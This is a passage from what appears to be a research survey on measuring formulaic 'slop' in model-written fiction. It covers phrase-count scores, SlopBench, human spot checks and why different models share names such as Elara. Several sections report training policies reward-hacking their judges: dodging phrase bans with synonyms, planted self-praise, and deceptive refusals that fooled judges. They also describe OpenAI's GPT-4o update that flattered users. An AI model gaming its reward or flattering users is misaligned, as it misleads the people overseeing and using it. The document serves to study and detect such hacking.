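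The total score can fall even when one component gets worse. Suppose each component runs from 0 to 100, and a policy starts with 50 for words, 20 for contrasts and 10 for trigrams, which gives a total of 36.5. Later in training it stops using the listed words, but its contrast score rises to 80. The total falls to 21.5, although the policy now writes "not X, but Y" much more often. A developer who uses the score to monitor training therefore needs to check each component.

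A score of zero is also the wrong target, because people use some of the listed words. *Slop Score Analysis* (skills.sh, 2026) describes a program with the same three components and gives rough reference values of 10 for human writing, 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the upper 40s for GPT-4o and the upper 70s for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it doesn't identify the texts that produced them. A policy that scored well below 10 might be avoiding ordinary vocabulary.

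### Finding "not X but Y"

Contrasts are harder to count than words because they have no fixed wording. EQ-Bench's program first searches the text with regular expressions, then checks the parts of speech in the matches.

A second check is useful because the regular expressions that Paech and colleagues published for the same construction can produce false matches. One of them matches "not" followed within about 80 characters by a dash and another word. It correctly matches "The phone was not just a device — it was an extension of its owner", but it also matches "He had not eaten — nobody had that day", which contains no such contrast.

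NC Bench (2026), a website that checks model-written fiction for bad habits, made the opposite error when it tested a horror scene of about 2,800 words by GPT-5. The checker gave the scene 100% for avoiding overuse of "not X but Y", even though it includes "Not echo. Rehearsal.", "Not pain. Knowledge.", "Not a complaint. A label." and at least three more such contrasts. The expressions from Paech's team would also miss these fragments, because they only match text with a dash, the word "but" or a pronoun such as "it" after the break.

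The same checker compared the scene with a list of 290 words classed as typical of AI and flagged 13 uses. Three were "stomach" and three were "weight", both unsurprising words in a horror story. The checker lowered the vocabulary score for these words but did not detect a habit that many readers would notice by the third example.

### What experts mean by slop

Phrase counts cover only part of what people mean by slop. For Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, 19 people with expertise in writing, journalism, linguistics, language technology or philosophy defined the term and listed its characteristics. The team sorted their answers into three themes:

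| Theme | Problems, with the number of experts who raised each |
|---|---|
| Usefulness of the information | Relevance (9), density (5) |
| Quality of the information | Factual accuracy (7), bias (2) |
| Style | Repetition (7), coherence (6), verbosity (5), fluency (4), tone (3), formulaic structure (2), needlessly complex words (1) |

Counting overused phrases detects repetition and some formulaic writing, but it can't measure whether a paragraph is relevant, which was the concern the experts raised most often.

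Three professional copy editors then applied these categories to news articles, some written by humans and some by models, and to short answers to search queries. The editors first decided whether each text was slop, then marked and labelled the problem passages. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers so the team could compare their verdicts.

They often marked the same places. Within the articles, pairs of editors had overlap scores between 0.64 and 0.80 for their highlighted passages. But they hardly agreed on which texts were slop. The team measured this with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

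κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. On average, the editors called 36% of the articles slop. Two editors who each did so at that rate would agree on about 54% of articles by chance, and on about 59% with a κ of 0.11.

Shaib and colleagues caution that κ looks poor when one label is less common, so they also report Gwet's AC1, a measure less sensitive to this problem. The three pairs still reached only 0.07 to 0.21. Agreement on particular problems varied widely:

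| Problem | Agreement (AC1) |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.75 |
| Bias | 0.73 |
| Density | 0.55 |
| Coherence | 0.51 |
| Relevance | 0.24 |
| Tone | 0.24 |
| Structure, including repetition and formulaic writing | 0.15 |

Editors agreed least about structure, the category closest to what phrase counters measure. This may be because an editor who reads a single article can't see that the model uses the same phrase in hundreds of others. Phrase counts are repeatable even when editors disagree, but that disagreement makes the editors' labels a weak standard for testing whether the counts measure slop.

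Standard text metrics did not predict the editors' labels well, although features based on sentence grammar improved accuracy somewhat. The editors' overall verdicts correlated with qualities such as coherence and relevance, which have no adequate automatic measures. Reasoning models also failed to identify slop reliably or extract the passages responsible. Shaib's team concludes that fully automated measurement remains an open problem. The team studied news and factual answers, where relevance and accuracy matter differently than in a story.

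### SlopBench

Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, tested how well surface counts can rank 18 recent models. They wrote 112 tasks covering emails, essays, workplace chat and social media posts, but no fiction. Each model answered each task up to ten times, which produced 19,928 texts. The overall score combines four habits:

| Habit | Weight | What the program measures |
|---|---|---|
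| Excess length | 35% | Words beyond the requested range |
| Repeated openings | 30% | Answers to the same task that start with the same five words |
| Uniform paragraphs | 20% | Variation in paragraph length, compared with human text |
| Stock constructions | 15% | Rates of 16 kinds of expression, compared with human text |

For a stock construction that people also use, the score rises from 0 at the human rate to 100 at three times that rate:

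score = 100 × (ρ − 1) / 2, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100

The word in the earlier example has a ratio of 30 and scores 100. If a developer cut its use by 90%, from 1,200 to 120 per million, the ratio would fall to 3 but the score would still be 100. The scale is therefore a poor way to track one policy through training.

In practice, the scale is almost binary. Of the 64 median scores across the models, covering 16 kinds of expression in four kinds of writing, 33 are 0 and 15 are 100. Another 12 are excluded because neither people nor models used the expression. Three are 50, the fixed score for an expression that models use but the human texts lack. Only one is a graded score between 0 and 100.

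Six kinds of expression have a median score of 0 wherever they are counted, which means the typical model used them no more than people had, though some models may still overuse them. Three are among the best-known signs of model writing: "delve", elevated nouns such as "tapestry", and "as an AI". The other three are "do not hesitate", ritual good wishes and requests for readers to engage with a post. Developers may have trained these habits away, or the habits may be more common in other kinds of writing. SlopBench has no earlier models for comparison, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

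"Not X but Y" also had a median of 0 in emails, chat and social posts, and its median was above 0 only in essays. In contrast, Paech and colleagues found that some models used a similar construction 6.3 times as often as human writers. The two projects used different models, search patterns and texts, so the rate in one kind of writing is a poor guide to the rate in another.

### Repetition without a phrase list

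SlopBench's measure of repeated openings is more promising for fiction because it needs neither a list of phrases nor a human corpus. For one task, it amounts to:

score = 100 × (p − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

Here N is the number of answers and p is the share with the most common five-word opening. If ten answers all have different openings, p is 0.1 and the score is 0. If six of the ten share an opening, p is 0.6 and the score is about 56.

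A similar count could have detected the repeated opening line in the run by Raychev and colleagues if it had compared openings across prompts as well as within them. It would recognize only exact matches, so it would treat "Thanks for sending this over" and "Thank you for sending this" as different openings.

General vocabulary measures can miss the same problem. Roongta and colleagues measured the lexical diversity of each model's texts, or how varied their vocabulary is. Every model scored above the human corpus in every kind of writing, partly because some of the human texts were very short. Mistral Large was near the middle of the models on diversity but had by far the highest score for repeated openings, at 91.2.

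### Ranking models by slop

Kimi K2.6 had the lowest (best) overall score, 21.1, and Mistral Large had the highest (worst), 40.6. Roongta's team changed the score's weights at random 500 times. Mistral Large ranked worst in 97% of the trials and Kimi ranked best in 58%, but no trial kept the original order of all 18 models. When the team resampled the tasks instead, only Mistral Large's position was certain.

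The models' ranking also depended on the kind of writing. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 13.5 in workplace chat, the best of any model, and 40.4 on social posts, the second worst. A few unusual answers could also affect a score. Three of this model's 1,120 answers ran past 2,100 words when the task asked for 25 to 70, which helped raise its length score to 19.2. Capping each answer's contribution would have reduced that score to 8.3.

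The limit of three times the human rate had much less effect on the ranking. Setting it anywhere from 2 to 10 times moved no model by more than two places, partly because stock constructions carry only 15% of the weight.

Human votes were too noisy to confirm or refute the SlopBench ranking. Visitors to a website compared two texts and picked the sloppier one, and the models were rated from these votes, with a higher rating meaning cleaner writing. If the benchmark and the voters agreed, the correlation between these ratings and SlopBench scores should be clearly negative. It was −0.115, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.55 to 0.37. But 15 of the 18 ratings were within the range that chance would produce if all the models were equally sloppy.

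Roongta and colleagues conclude that developers should look at the four habits separately and treat the overall score as one of many possible weightings. They chose the weights themselves, and they disclose that they work for Slashy, which sells an AI email client. Slashy's public leaderboard uses a different formula, and its ranking of the same models correlates at only 0.21 with the paper's.

### The human baseline

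Every ratio depends on the human texts in the denominator. Paech and colleagues compare the models' phrases with those in a mixture of Reddit stories and older books from Project Gutenberg. For single words they use wordfreq, which gives frequencies in general text, although the models write fiction. Characters in stories nod, mutter and lean more than people do in news reports, and "nodded", "muttered" and "leaned" appear in most of the models' fingerprints.

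The effect can be large. If the word in the earlier example occurs 40 times per million in human fiction but only 10 times in general text, the model's ratio is 30 against fiction and 120 against general text. A human novelist who used the word at the average rate for fiction would have a ratio of 4 against general text.

The age of the human comparison texts also matters. The widest gap in SlopBench is for the em dash, which models used between 1.5 and 16.5 times per 1,000 words, compared with at most 0.041 in the human texts. Those texts are old Enron emails, blog posts, early tweets and Discord messages from 2019 and 2020, and many of the writers probably typed a hyphen or nothing at all. Roongta and colleagues accept that the gap may reflect typography and the age of the texts as well as style. The gap could be much smaller in a comparison with published novels.

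A newer human corpus would reduce this problem but might contain text written by models. Stories the policy wrote before training offer another baseline. If a model used a word 1,200 times per million words both before and after training, 30 times the rate in human fiction, this round of training did not increase its use of the word. If the rate rose from 100 to 1,200, the judge is a plausible cause.

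### New habits and repeated plots

A fixed list can't detect a habit that nobody has added to it. The LLM Cliché Highlighter, a public tool, tracks 38 signs of AI writing, and Fast Company Middle East notes that its design doesn't let it evolve as models change. Someone making a list before GPT-5.1 would have had little reason to include OpenAI's goblins. A new fingerprint should detect "goblin" easily because the word is rare in most human text, and it should also detect "galactic" in the stories from the run by Baldo and colleagues.

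Even a new fingerprint would miss most repeated plots, because stories can share a plot without sharing any unusual phrases. For example, a hundred stories might all have a stranger arrive near the end and reveal that the hero's crime secretly saved the town, but the stranger could be a nurse, a tax inspector or a ghost. Baldo's monitor flagged this kind of twist. To count such patterns, a researcher would need people or a model to describe each plot before comparing the descriptions.

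Counting specific words can also miss a setting that the stories share. If the policy replaced "galactic" with "interstellar", "orbital" and "cosmic", the count would fall even though the stories were still set in space.

### When a policy avoids the list

Developers can also subtract a slop score from the judge's reward, which rewards the policy for replacing listed phrases with unlisted ones. "Her voice was barely above a whisper" might become "her voice was hardly more than a breath". If the policy uses the new phrase as often as the old one, the slop score falls even though the writing is no better for the reader.

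To measure this shift, researchers would need to count unlisted patterns too. One way is to add up all the uses beyond the human rate:

total excess = sum of max(0, f_policy(p) − f_human(p)) over all patterns p

Suppose listed phrases account for 1,000 excess uses per million words before training, and unlisted phrases account for 200. After training, the listed excess is 0 and the unlisted excess is 900. Measured by the fixed list, training was a complete success, but total excess use has fallen only 25%, from 1,200 to 900.

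Paech and colleagues anticipated that new slop could emerge once the initial patterns were banned, but they did not report how much does. Their software can make a second fingerprint after the first ban, and according to notes in its settings, further rounds catch this new slop. However, the published sample settings add no new patterns in the second round, and the reported reductions of 83 to 92% for Gemma count only the banned patterns.

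They trained Gemma to avoid the phrases listed for it, then made a new fingerprint, which was closer to those of human authors than any other model's was. This is indirect evidence that Gemma didn't simply switch to the stock phrases of other models. But the comparison uses the order of the items in each fingerprint, so it doesn't show how heavily Gemma overused the items in its new one. Gemma also wasn't trained on a judge's score with a slop penalty.

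A 2023 study of machine translation by Jon and colleagues found that models can evade word bans by using small spelling changes or closely related forms. The policy that Wu and colleagues trained evaded its repetition penalty in a similar way. To measure this effect in fiction, researchers could penalize a random half of the phrases in a policy's fingerprint during training and track the other half. They could then make a new fingerprint at the end of training to find phrases that were in neither half.

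## Human spot checks and independent scores

A team needs human readers or a second judge to tell whether a policy's stories have become worse while its training score is still rising. Counting phrases can show only that the policy's wording has changed.

Spot checks help only if the team acts on what the readers notice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated evaluations before the release generally looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of the in-house experts who do "vibe checks" felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the scores and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days.

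The user trial was a weak independent score for this failure. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's trials also use such ratings as one measure. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on both the reward and the trial. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when trial results are good. A team training a story writer could set a similar rule before the run starts, such as pausing whenever readers prefer an earlier version.

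### Designing a spot check

The readers should not have written the rubric or seen the training scores, since either would lead them to look for what the judge rewards. They should read stories from the starting model as well as from later versions, because some habits will predate the training. Using the same prompts each time makes the versions easier to compare.

Checks every 20 to 25 training steps would match how often researchers have run independent judges. Comparing only the first and last versions of the trained model can reveal a problem but not when it began. In an early trial by Wang and colleagues, a model searching for the start of a planted habit compared only those two versions and chose step 631, although the habit had taken hold around step 116.

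Side-by-side reading is best for deciding whether the writing has improved. The reader sees two unlabeled stories for the same prompt in random order, one from the current policy and one from an earlier version. This comparison hides any habit that both versions share, so readers also need to read a batch of the current policy's stories on their own. They can use a random batch to see how common a habit is and a high-scoring batch to see what the judge may be rewarding.

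Wang's team checked their planted habits with a blind reading. Five of the researchers each rated the same 120 responses from four training runs. Each run supplied ten responses from before the habit took hold, ten from around that point and ten from later. After practising on separate examples, the researchers saw the responses in shuffled order, without the training step or score, and rated the habit in each as absent, weak or dominant. All five agreed on 85 responses, and their ratings differed by only one level on 34 of the other 35.

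The copy editors in the study by Shaib's team hardly agreed on which articles were slop. Wang's readers did agree, but they had an easier task because they knew which habit to look for. Their agreement shows that people can reliably recognize a habit once someone has described it, but not that they would discover it unaided. A team could therefore begin with open-ended reading, write down any suspected habit, and have other readers count it blind in a fresh sample.

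### How many texts to read

If a pattern occurs in a share p of the policy's texts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n texts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a pattern in 5% of texts, 58 texts give a chance just under 95%, and 59 give 95.2%. One sighting rarely looks like a pattern, though, so a reader may need to see it twice. The chance of that is:

1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n − 1)

| Share of texts with the pattern | Texts for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Texts for a 95% chance of seeing it twice |
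|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers hold only if the texts are a random sample, ideally from many different prompts, and the reader recognizes the pattern every time. If a pattern appears in 5% of texts and the reader recognizes it only half the time, the reader needs 119 texts for a 95% chance of spotting it at least once.

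The table also shows that if a careful reader finds no changed character names in 59 stories, the fault could still affect almost 5% of the policy's output, but probably not more.

A person reading 250 words a minute needs about four hours to read 59 stories of 1,000 words each. Reading that many from the starting model and then after every 25 steps of a 200-step run would take about 35 hours. Five stories are enough to catch a habit that affects half the output, so a team can read a few stories often and larger batches less often.

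### Reading the texts together

A shared theme is easy to miss if each reader sees only a few stories. Suppose a fifth of a policy's stories share a theme, and a team divides 60 stories evenly among 12 readers. Each reader gets five stories and has only a 26% chance of seeing the theme more than once, while someone who reads all 60 will see it about 12 times. If nobody has time for that, one person can read all the opening lines together, then all the endings, then a one-sentence summary of each plot.

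People who see a model's answers one at a time can be slow to notice a habit, as happened with the mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models. OpenAI writes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. The counts showed that both words had become more common, but the level did not seem alarming at the time.

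OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.4 used "goblin" and "gremlin" even more often. It compared training outputs that contained either word with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. Any team that keeps its rollouts and scores can make this comparison as soon as a reader suspects a habit. People still have to check the uses in context, since OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

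### What ties can show

Most verdicts in the human comparison by Jia and colleagues were ties. People compared the two policies trained from the team's supervised model with each other, and they also compared the policy trained against the generative judge with the supervised model. The table shows the generative-judge policy's results on the 166 test items.

| Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins minus losses, as a share of all items |
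|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supervised model | 47 | 106 | 13 | 20 points (95% interval: 12 to 29) |
| The version trained against a reward model | 28 | 120 | 18 | 6 points (95% interval: −2 to 14) |

The first result is solid evidence of improvement. If wins and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 47 to 13 would have a probability of about 1 in 80,000. But the improvement is modest, because readers saw no difference on 64% of the items.

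The second result doesn't establish which judge trained the better writer. A split of 28 to 18 or wider would occur by chance about 18% of the time. If the observed rates were the true ones, a team would need roughly 590 items for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The 120 ties don't show that the two models are equally good. The interval allows for a lead of up to 14 points, and a reader may call a tie because two texts are equally good, equally bad or too different to rank. Jia's team does not report who the readers were, how many judged each item or whether they knew which model had written which text.

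The version trained against the reward model won or tied on 138 of the 166 items, so its text is unlikely to have become unreadable, as an untuned model's did when the team trained it against the same judge. But ties can't rule out a habit that both versions share, such as a stock ending.

Human results also help to interpret an automatic score. On the team's own scorer, the policy trained against the generative judge scored 0.62 points higher than the supervised model and 0.24 points higher than the version trained against the reward model. The 0.24-point gap corresponds to a tie on 72% of items in the human comparison, which readers could not have inferred from the scores alone.

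### Dating the start of hacking

Testing a detection method requires knowing when hacking began, which is normally impossible. Wang and colleagues could date it in their self-praise run because they had planted the bias. That run is part of CHERRL, a test environment released in June 2026 that can reward particular words, a warm closing tone, a rigid format and self-praise. The team planted a bias toward each of these four habits in an instruction-following run and a health run, for eight runs in total.

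They dated the onset of hacking to the step by which both the average bonus and the habit's frequency in top-scoring responses had crossed their thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

| Task | Rewarded habit | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm closing tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words, such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 |
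| Instructions | Particular words, such as "empower" | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Warm closing tone | None | – |
| Health | Rigid format | None | – |

The odds ratio compares the odds of finding the habit in good responses with the odds in the rest, over the first 60 steps. A lower ratio roughly corresponds to a later onset across all six runs, but six runs are too few to establish the link. The team thinks the two remaining habits never took hold because they were too rare on those tasks for the policy to discover in time.

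A smaller bonus delayed hacking but did not prevent it. In the health run that rewarded particular words, hacking began at step 70 with a bonus of 1, step 91 with a bonus of 0.5, and step 133 with a bonus of 0.3. A team that finds no problem at step 100 may therefore still have a weakly biased judge.

At least 16% of responses received the bonus by the time of onset. A person reading 18 random responses would have a 95% chance of seeing a habit that common, so regular reading could catch some of these habits before their official onset.

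None of CHERRL's training tasks is creative writing, but the team tested the finished policies on WritingBench, the writing benchmark on which Jia's model had scored well despite its unreadable output. In the health runs, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 3.3, compared with 4.1 for the policy trained without any bonus. This damage carried over from training on health tasks, so it doesn't show how soon a model trained to write stories would learn to exploit the same biases.

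### An automatic detector

Wang's team also built an agent, a language model that can use tools, to find the onset from training records. It had access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. The agent compared early and late responses, identified a possible habit, measured how often it appeared, and narrowed the search to the steps where it became common.

The best version detected hacking in all six runs where it occurred. In five of them, it estimated the onset to within 16 steps of the reference date. In the format run, where the habit spread gradually, its estimate was 82 steps late but still within the range that different thresholds gave. A simpler monitor, which read three responses at each of 16 steps without comparing steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Showing it the scores did not reduce the number it missed.

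The agent sometimes estimated closely when a habit began but misidentified the habit. In the health run that rewarded "feel free", it placed the onset five steps early and labelled the problem length inflation, although it cited the phrase as evidence. A developer who acted on the label alone would have penalized length instead of the phrase.

All six runs tested contained hacking, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The two runs without hacking would have been an obvious way to check this. The same researchers planted the habits and built the detector. Most of those habits leave clear traces in wording or layout. Unearned plot twists would be harder to find, because the agent would have to judge whether the story had prepared for each one.

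### Costs and blind spots

| Method | Approximate cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| People reading samples | Four hours for 59 stories of 1,000 words | Rare habits, and shared themes if each person reads only a few texts |
| A second judge from another model family | 20 times the training judge's token price in one study | Errors it shares with the training judge, and repetition across texts |
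| A model reading batches of rollouts | About 5 cents per run for Wang's agent | Faults it can't recognize, and habits too rare to appear in the batch |

The cost of a second judge can be estimated from the setup in *Rubric Dropout*, where GPT-4o-mini provided the training reward and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy every 20 steps. Such checks are affordable if the second judge grades only a sample of the stories. In a run with 512 stories per step, the training judge scores 10,240 stories in 20 steps. If the second judge costs 20 times as much per story and grades 100 of them, it adds about 20% to the cost of judging. Mahmoud and colleagues used a more demanding check, in which a three-model panel graded every criterion for 300 prompts each time.

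In the medical run in *Rubric Dropout*, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. Claude may be a stricter grader, so the gap alone doesn't prove hacking. But constant strictness can't explain why Claude's scores fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose. The decline could still reflect a change in Claude's errors as the policy's style changed, so people should read responses from before and after the peak.

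A second judge also gives no warning when a text fools both judges, as the deceptive refusals did in the experiment by Liu's team. A model that reads batches might miss such text too.

Of the automatic methods, only reading stories in batches can detect a shared theme, but a small batch can miss it. The monitor that Baldo and colleagues used read a batch of two stories for each of 16 prompts, and had to find a pattern under at least two of the prompts. If a habit appears in 5% of stories, a single batch meets that condition only 47% of the time, even if the monitor recognizes every instance. With four separate batches, the chance that at least one meets it rises to 92%.

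## Why different models share the same verbal habits

Models from competing companies share some verbal habits, even though a habit rewarded by a judge in one training run should be picked up only by the policy in that run. Either the companies' judges reward the same things, or the habits spread in some other way.

### Which habits models share

Paech and colleagues compared the slop fingerprints of 67 models, counting members of the same family separately. "Flickered" appears in 98.5% of the fingerprints, and "muttered" and "leaned" in 82.1%. These figures probably overstate the agreement, because comparing single words against general text makes ordinary storytelling vocabulary look overused. "Containment" and "addendum" also appear in about three-quarters of the fingerprints, perhaps because several prompts called for stories written as official reports.

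Shared phrases are better evidence because the team compared them with human stories and books. With common words removed, "voice barely above a whisper" appears in 68.7% of the fingerprints, "air thick scent" in 49.3% and "smile playing lips" in 43.3%. One Mistral model used "eyes never leaving" 102 times in its answers to 96 prompts.

The team measured how differently each pair of models ranked the same expressions, then grouped the pairs with the smallest average differences. Models from the same family grouped together, and rankings differed clearly between families. The models therefore share some phrases but also have others that are typical of their own family.

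Different models also tend to use the same names and settings. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories from four developers' models, using only "Write a story" and close variants as prompts. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The table gives the rates for four of these words per million words of text.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | OLMo 7B Think | Contemporary novels |
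|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |

All four models write about lighthouses, but they mostly use different character names. Gemini favours Elias, GPT favours Mara and OLMo favours Elara. Claude rarely uses any of the three, but it titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The 88.3% figure combines these separate preferences, so it doesn't mean that all four models tell the same story. Even GPT, which mentions lighthouses least, mentions them about 240 times as often as contemporary novelists do.

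Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 versions of ten models write stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five given pictograms in order. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages, and in one test Elias Thorne became the dominant full name in Gemini's stories. On average, a model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its characters.

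The team measured repetition by the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name:

collision probability = sum of c_i(c_i − 1) over all names / (N(N − 1))

Here c_i is the number of characters with name i, and N is the total number of characters. If four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six all have different names, the probability is 12/90, or 13%. The average across models was 7.3%. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception because it named characters in only 12% of its stories.

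Story openings repeat less than names do. For the median model, the most common four-word opening accounted for 2.7 to 4.4% of openings, although the highest figure for any model was 22%. Phrases that introduce a turn partway through a story were more widely shared. The most common one in Spanish appeared in the output of all 20 versions, and the most common one in French in 19.

Asking for fewer clichés didn't help. An instruction to avoid clichéd names raised the average collision probability by 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance, and raised it for 13 of the 20 versions. In one set of stories, the instruction also raised the share of the most common sentence opening from 32.5% to 53.8%.

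### Similar ideas in different words

Models can also share ideas without sharing phrases. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and compared the meanings of their responses. A separate model converted each response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had a similarity close to 1. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o even used several of the same phrases to describe a line of iPhone cases.

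These averages are hard to interpret because two answers to the same request share a subject even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Among pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8, the main threshold for calling responses alike. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same question explains only part of the similarity.

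Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the original study's main example, metaphors about time. Jiang's team had described two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In 750 new responses from 15 models, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver, and the rest included many rarer comparisons. In 2,150 responses that Jiang's team supplied from 43 other models, the shares were 90.2% and 3.3%. The preference for rivers is real, but time drew some of the least varied responses of the 12 topics Schaeffer's team tried.

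Neither team collected metaphors from people, who might also mostly choose a river. *Echoes in AI* (Xu and colleagues, 2025), which Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite, did compare models' stories with human ones, and found plot diversity seven to nine times lower in the models' stories.

### Shared pretraining text

Most large models first learn from overlapping collections of books and web pages. If these texts cause a shared habit, the habit should be common in human writing and already appear in base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions.

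This explanation fits the river metaphor, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity, but it fits the lighthouse and Elara poorly. It is easier to check for OLMo 3 because the model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* compares how often the same words occur per million words in that data and in the finished model's stories.

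| Word | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in later training data | OLMo's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| Elara | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

Amateur fiction doesn't supply the missing examples, since "Elara" occurred only six times in 272,600 human stories from r/WritingPrompts. Popular names in real life don't explain the pattern either. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared each language's five most common fictional names with the five most common in population records and found an overlap only in French. Leo came first on both French lists, but it accounted for 16.6% of characters and only 0.7% of births.

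Overall word counts can't rule out pretraining as the cause of shared habits. A setting that is rare in fiction as a whole could still be a base model's most likely choice when asked for a story with no details given. Hamilton and Mimno counted words in OLMo's training data but did not test this by collecting stories from its base model.

### Learning from other models' outputs

Developers often train a new model on responses written by older ones during a stage called supervised fine-tuning. If verbal habits spread this way, words that people rarely use should be common in the new model's training examples before they become common in its stories.

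The name Elara fits this prediction. It is 90 times as common in the fiction in OLMo's post-training data as in its pretraining fiction. Since human writers hardly use the name, other models probably wrote most of the later examples of it. OLMo's reasoning version was trained on about 2.3 million responses from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

Imitation doesn't explain the frequency of "lighthouse" as easily. The word is only about twice as common in the later training fiction as in the pretraining fiction, but OLMo uses it almost 200 times as often as the later fiction does. This may be because much of the later fiction answers detailed requests, including requests for fan fiction, while Hamilton and Mimno asked for a story without specifying anything. A small number of lighthouse stories could have a large effect if they are concentrated among the answers to open requests. Researchers could check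 this by counting the word separately in answers to open and detailed requests.

OpenAI's account of the goblins shows how a reward can start a verbal habit that then enters a later model's training examples. Although the faulty reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality. OpenAI also found many of these words in the supervised fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5, along with excessive mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

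Those examples may have passed the habit to GPT-5.5, but the reward may also have contributed, because OpenAI removed it only after that model's training had begun. OpenAI's evidence covers only its own models, but habits could plausibly spread between companies in a similar way when one trains on another's outputs. Jiang and colleagues list model-written training data as a possible cause of the sameness they found, but say the exact causes remain unclear because companies keep their training details private.

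### Shared preference data and similar judges

Companies might also train on the same preference data or use judges with the same preferences. In either case, a story about Elara in a lighthouse should score higher than an otherwise similar story without either.

OLMo's training data partly supports this explanation. At least one of the 11 common words appeared in 3.0% of the stories in its supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% of the preferred stories in its direct preference optimization (DPO) data, and 13.8% of 341 stories from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Hamilton and Mimno think all current models were probably trained on such preference data, but most companies don't publish theirs.

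The 8.0% figure also doesn't show whether the words are more common in preferred stories than in rejected ones, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each pair. If 8% of the rejected stories also contain the words, the pairs may do little to train the model to favour them, whereas if only 2% do, the pairs probably teach the preference directly. OLMo's data is public, so anyone can count the rejected stories.

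Two companies could also get the same result from different data if their annotators have the same bias. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that annotators tend to prefer familiar text. A small preference for the familiar can have a large effect. Suppose a text's reward includes a bonus of α × log π₀(y), where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes text y, and the penalty for drifting from that model has strength k. If the texts are equal in every other way, full optimization gives:

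new odds = (starting odds)^(1 + α/k)

With α/k = 4, a setting that starts twice as likely as its rival ends up 32 (2⁵) times as likely. If two companies' models both lean slightly towards lighthouses, both will end up writing about them most of the time. If one leans towards the name Elias and the other towards Mara, each will overuse a different name. This matches the four developers' stories, but nobody has shown that their starting models all leaned towards lighthouses.

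The evidence that judges share the same preferences is indirect. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each response and found that language-model judges and reward models matched human ratings less well when people's preferences differed. Judges would produce this result whether they shared one standard of quality or each applied a different one, because the study compared them with people, not with one another.

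Policies trained against a judge of writing developed different habits in different experiments. Baldo and colleagues' policy settled on galactic settings, and Wu and colleagues' policy often began with "Early morning". Neither habit is among the 11 common words. The runs used different prompts and starting models as well as different judges, so they are weak evidence against a shared taste.

A more direct test would be to replace the name Elara in stories with one that novelists often use, then have judge models from several companies score both versions. If most judges scored the originals higher, they would share a preference that training could exploit.

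### Narrowing during training

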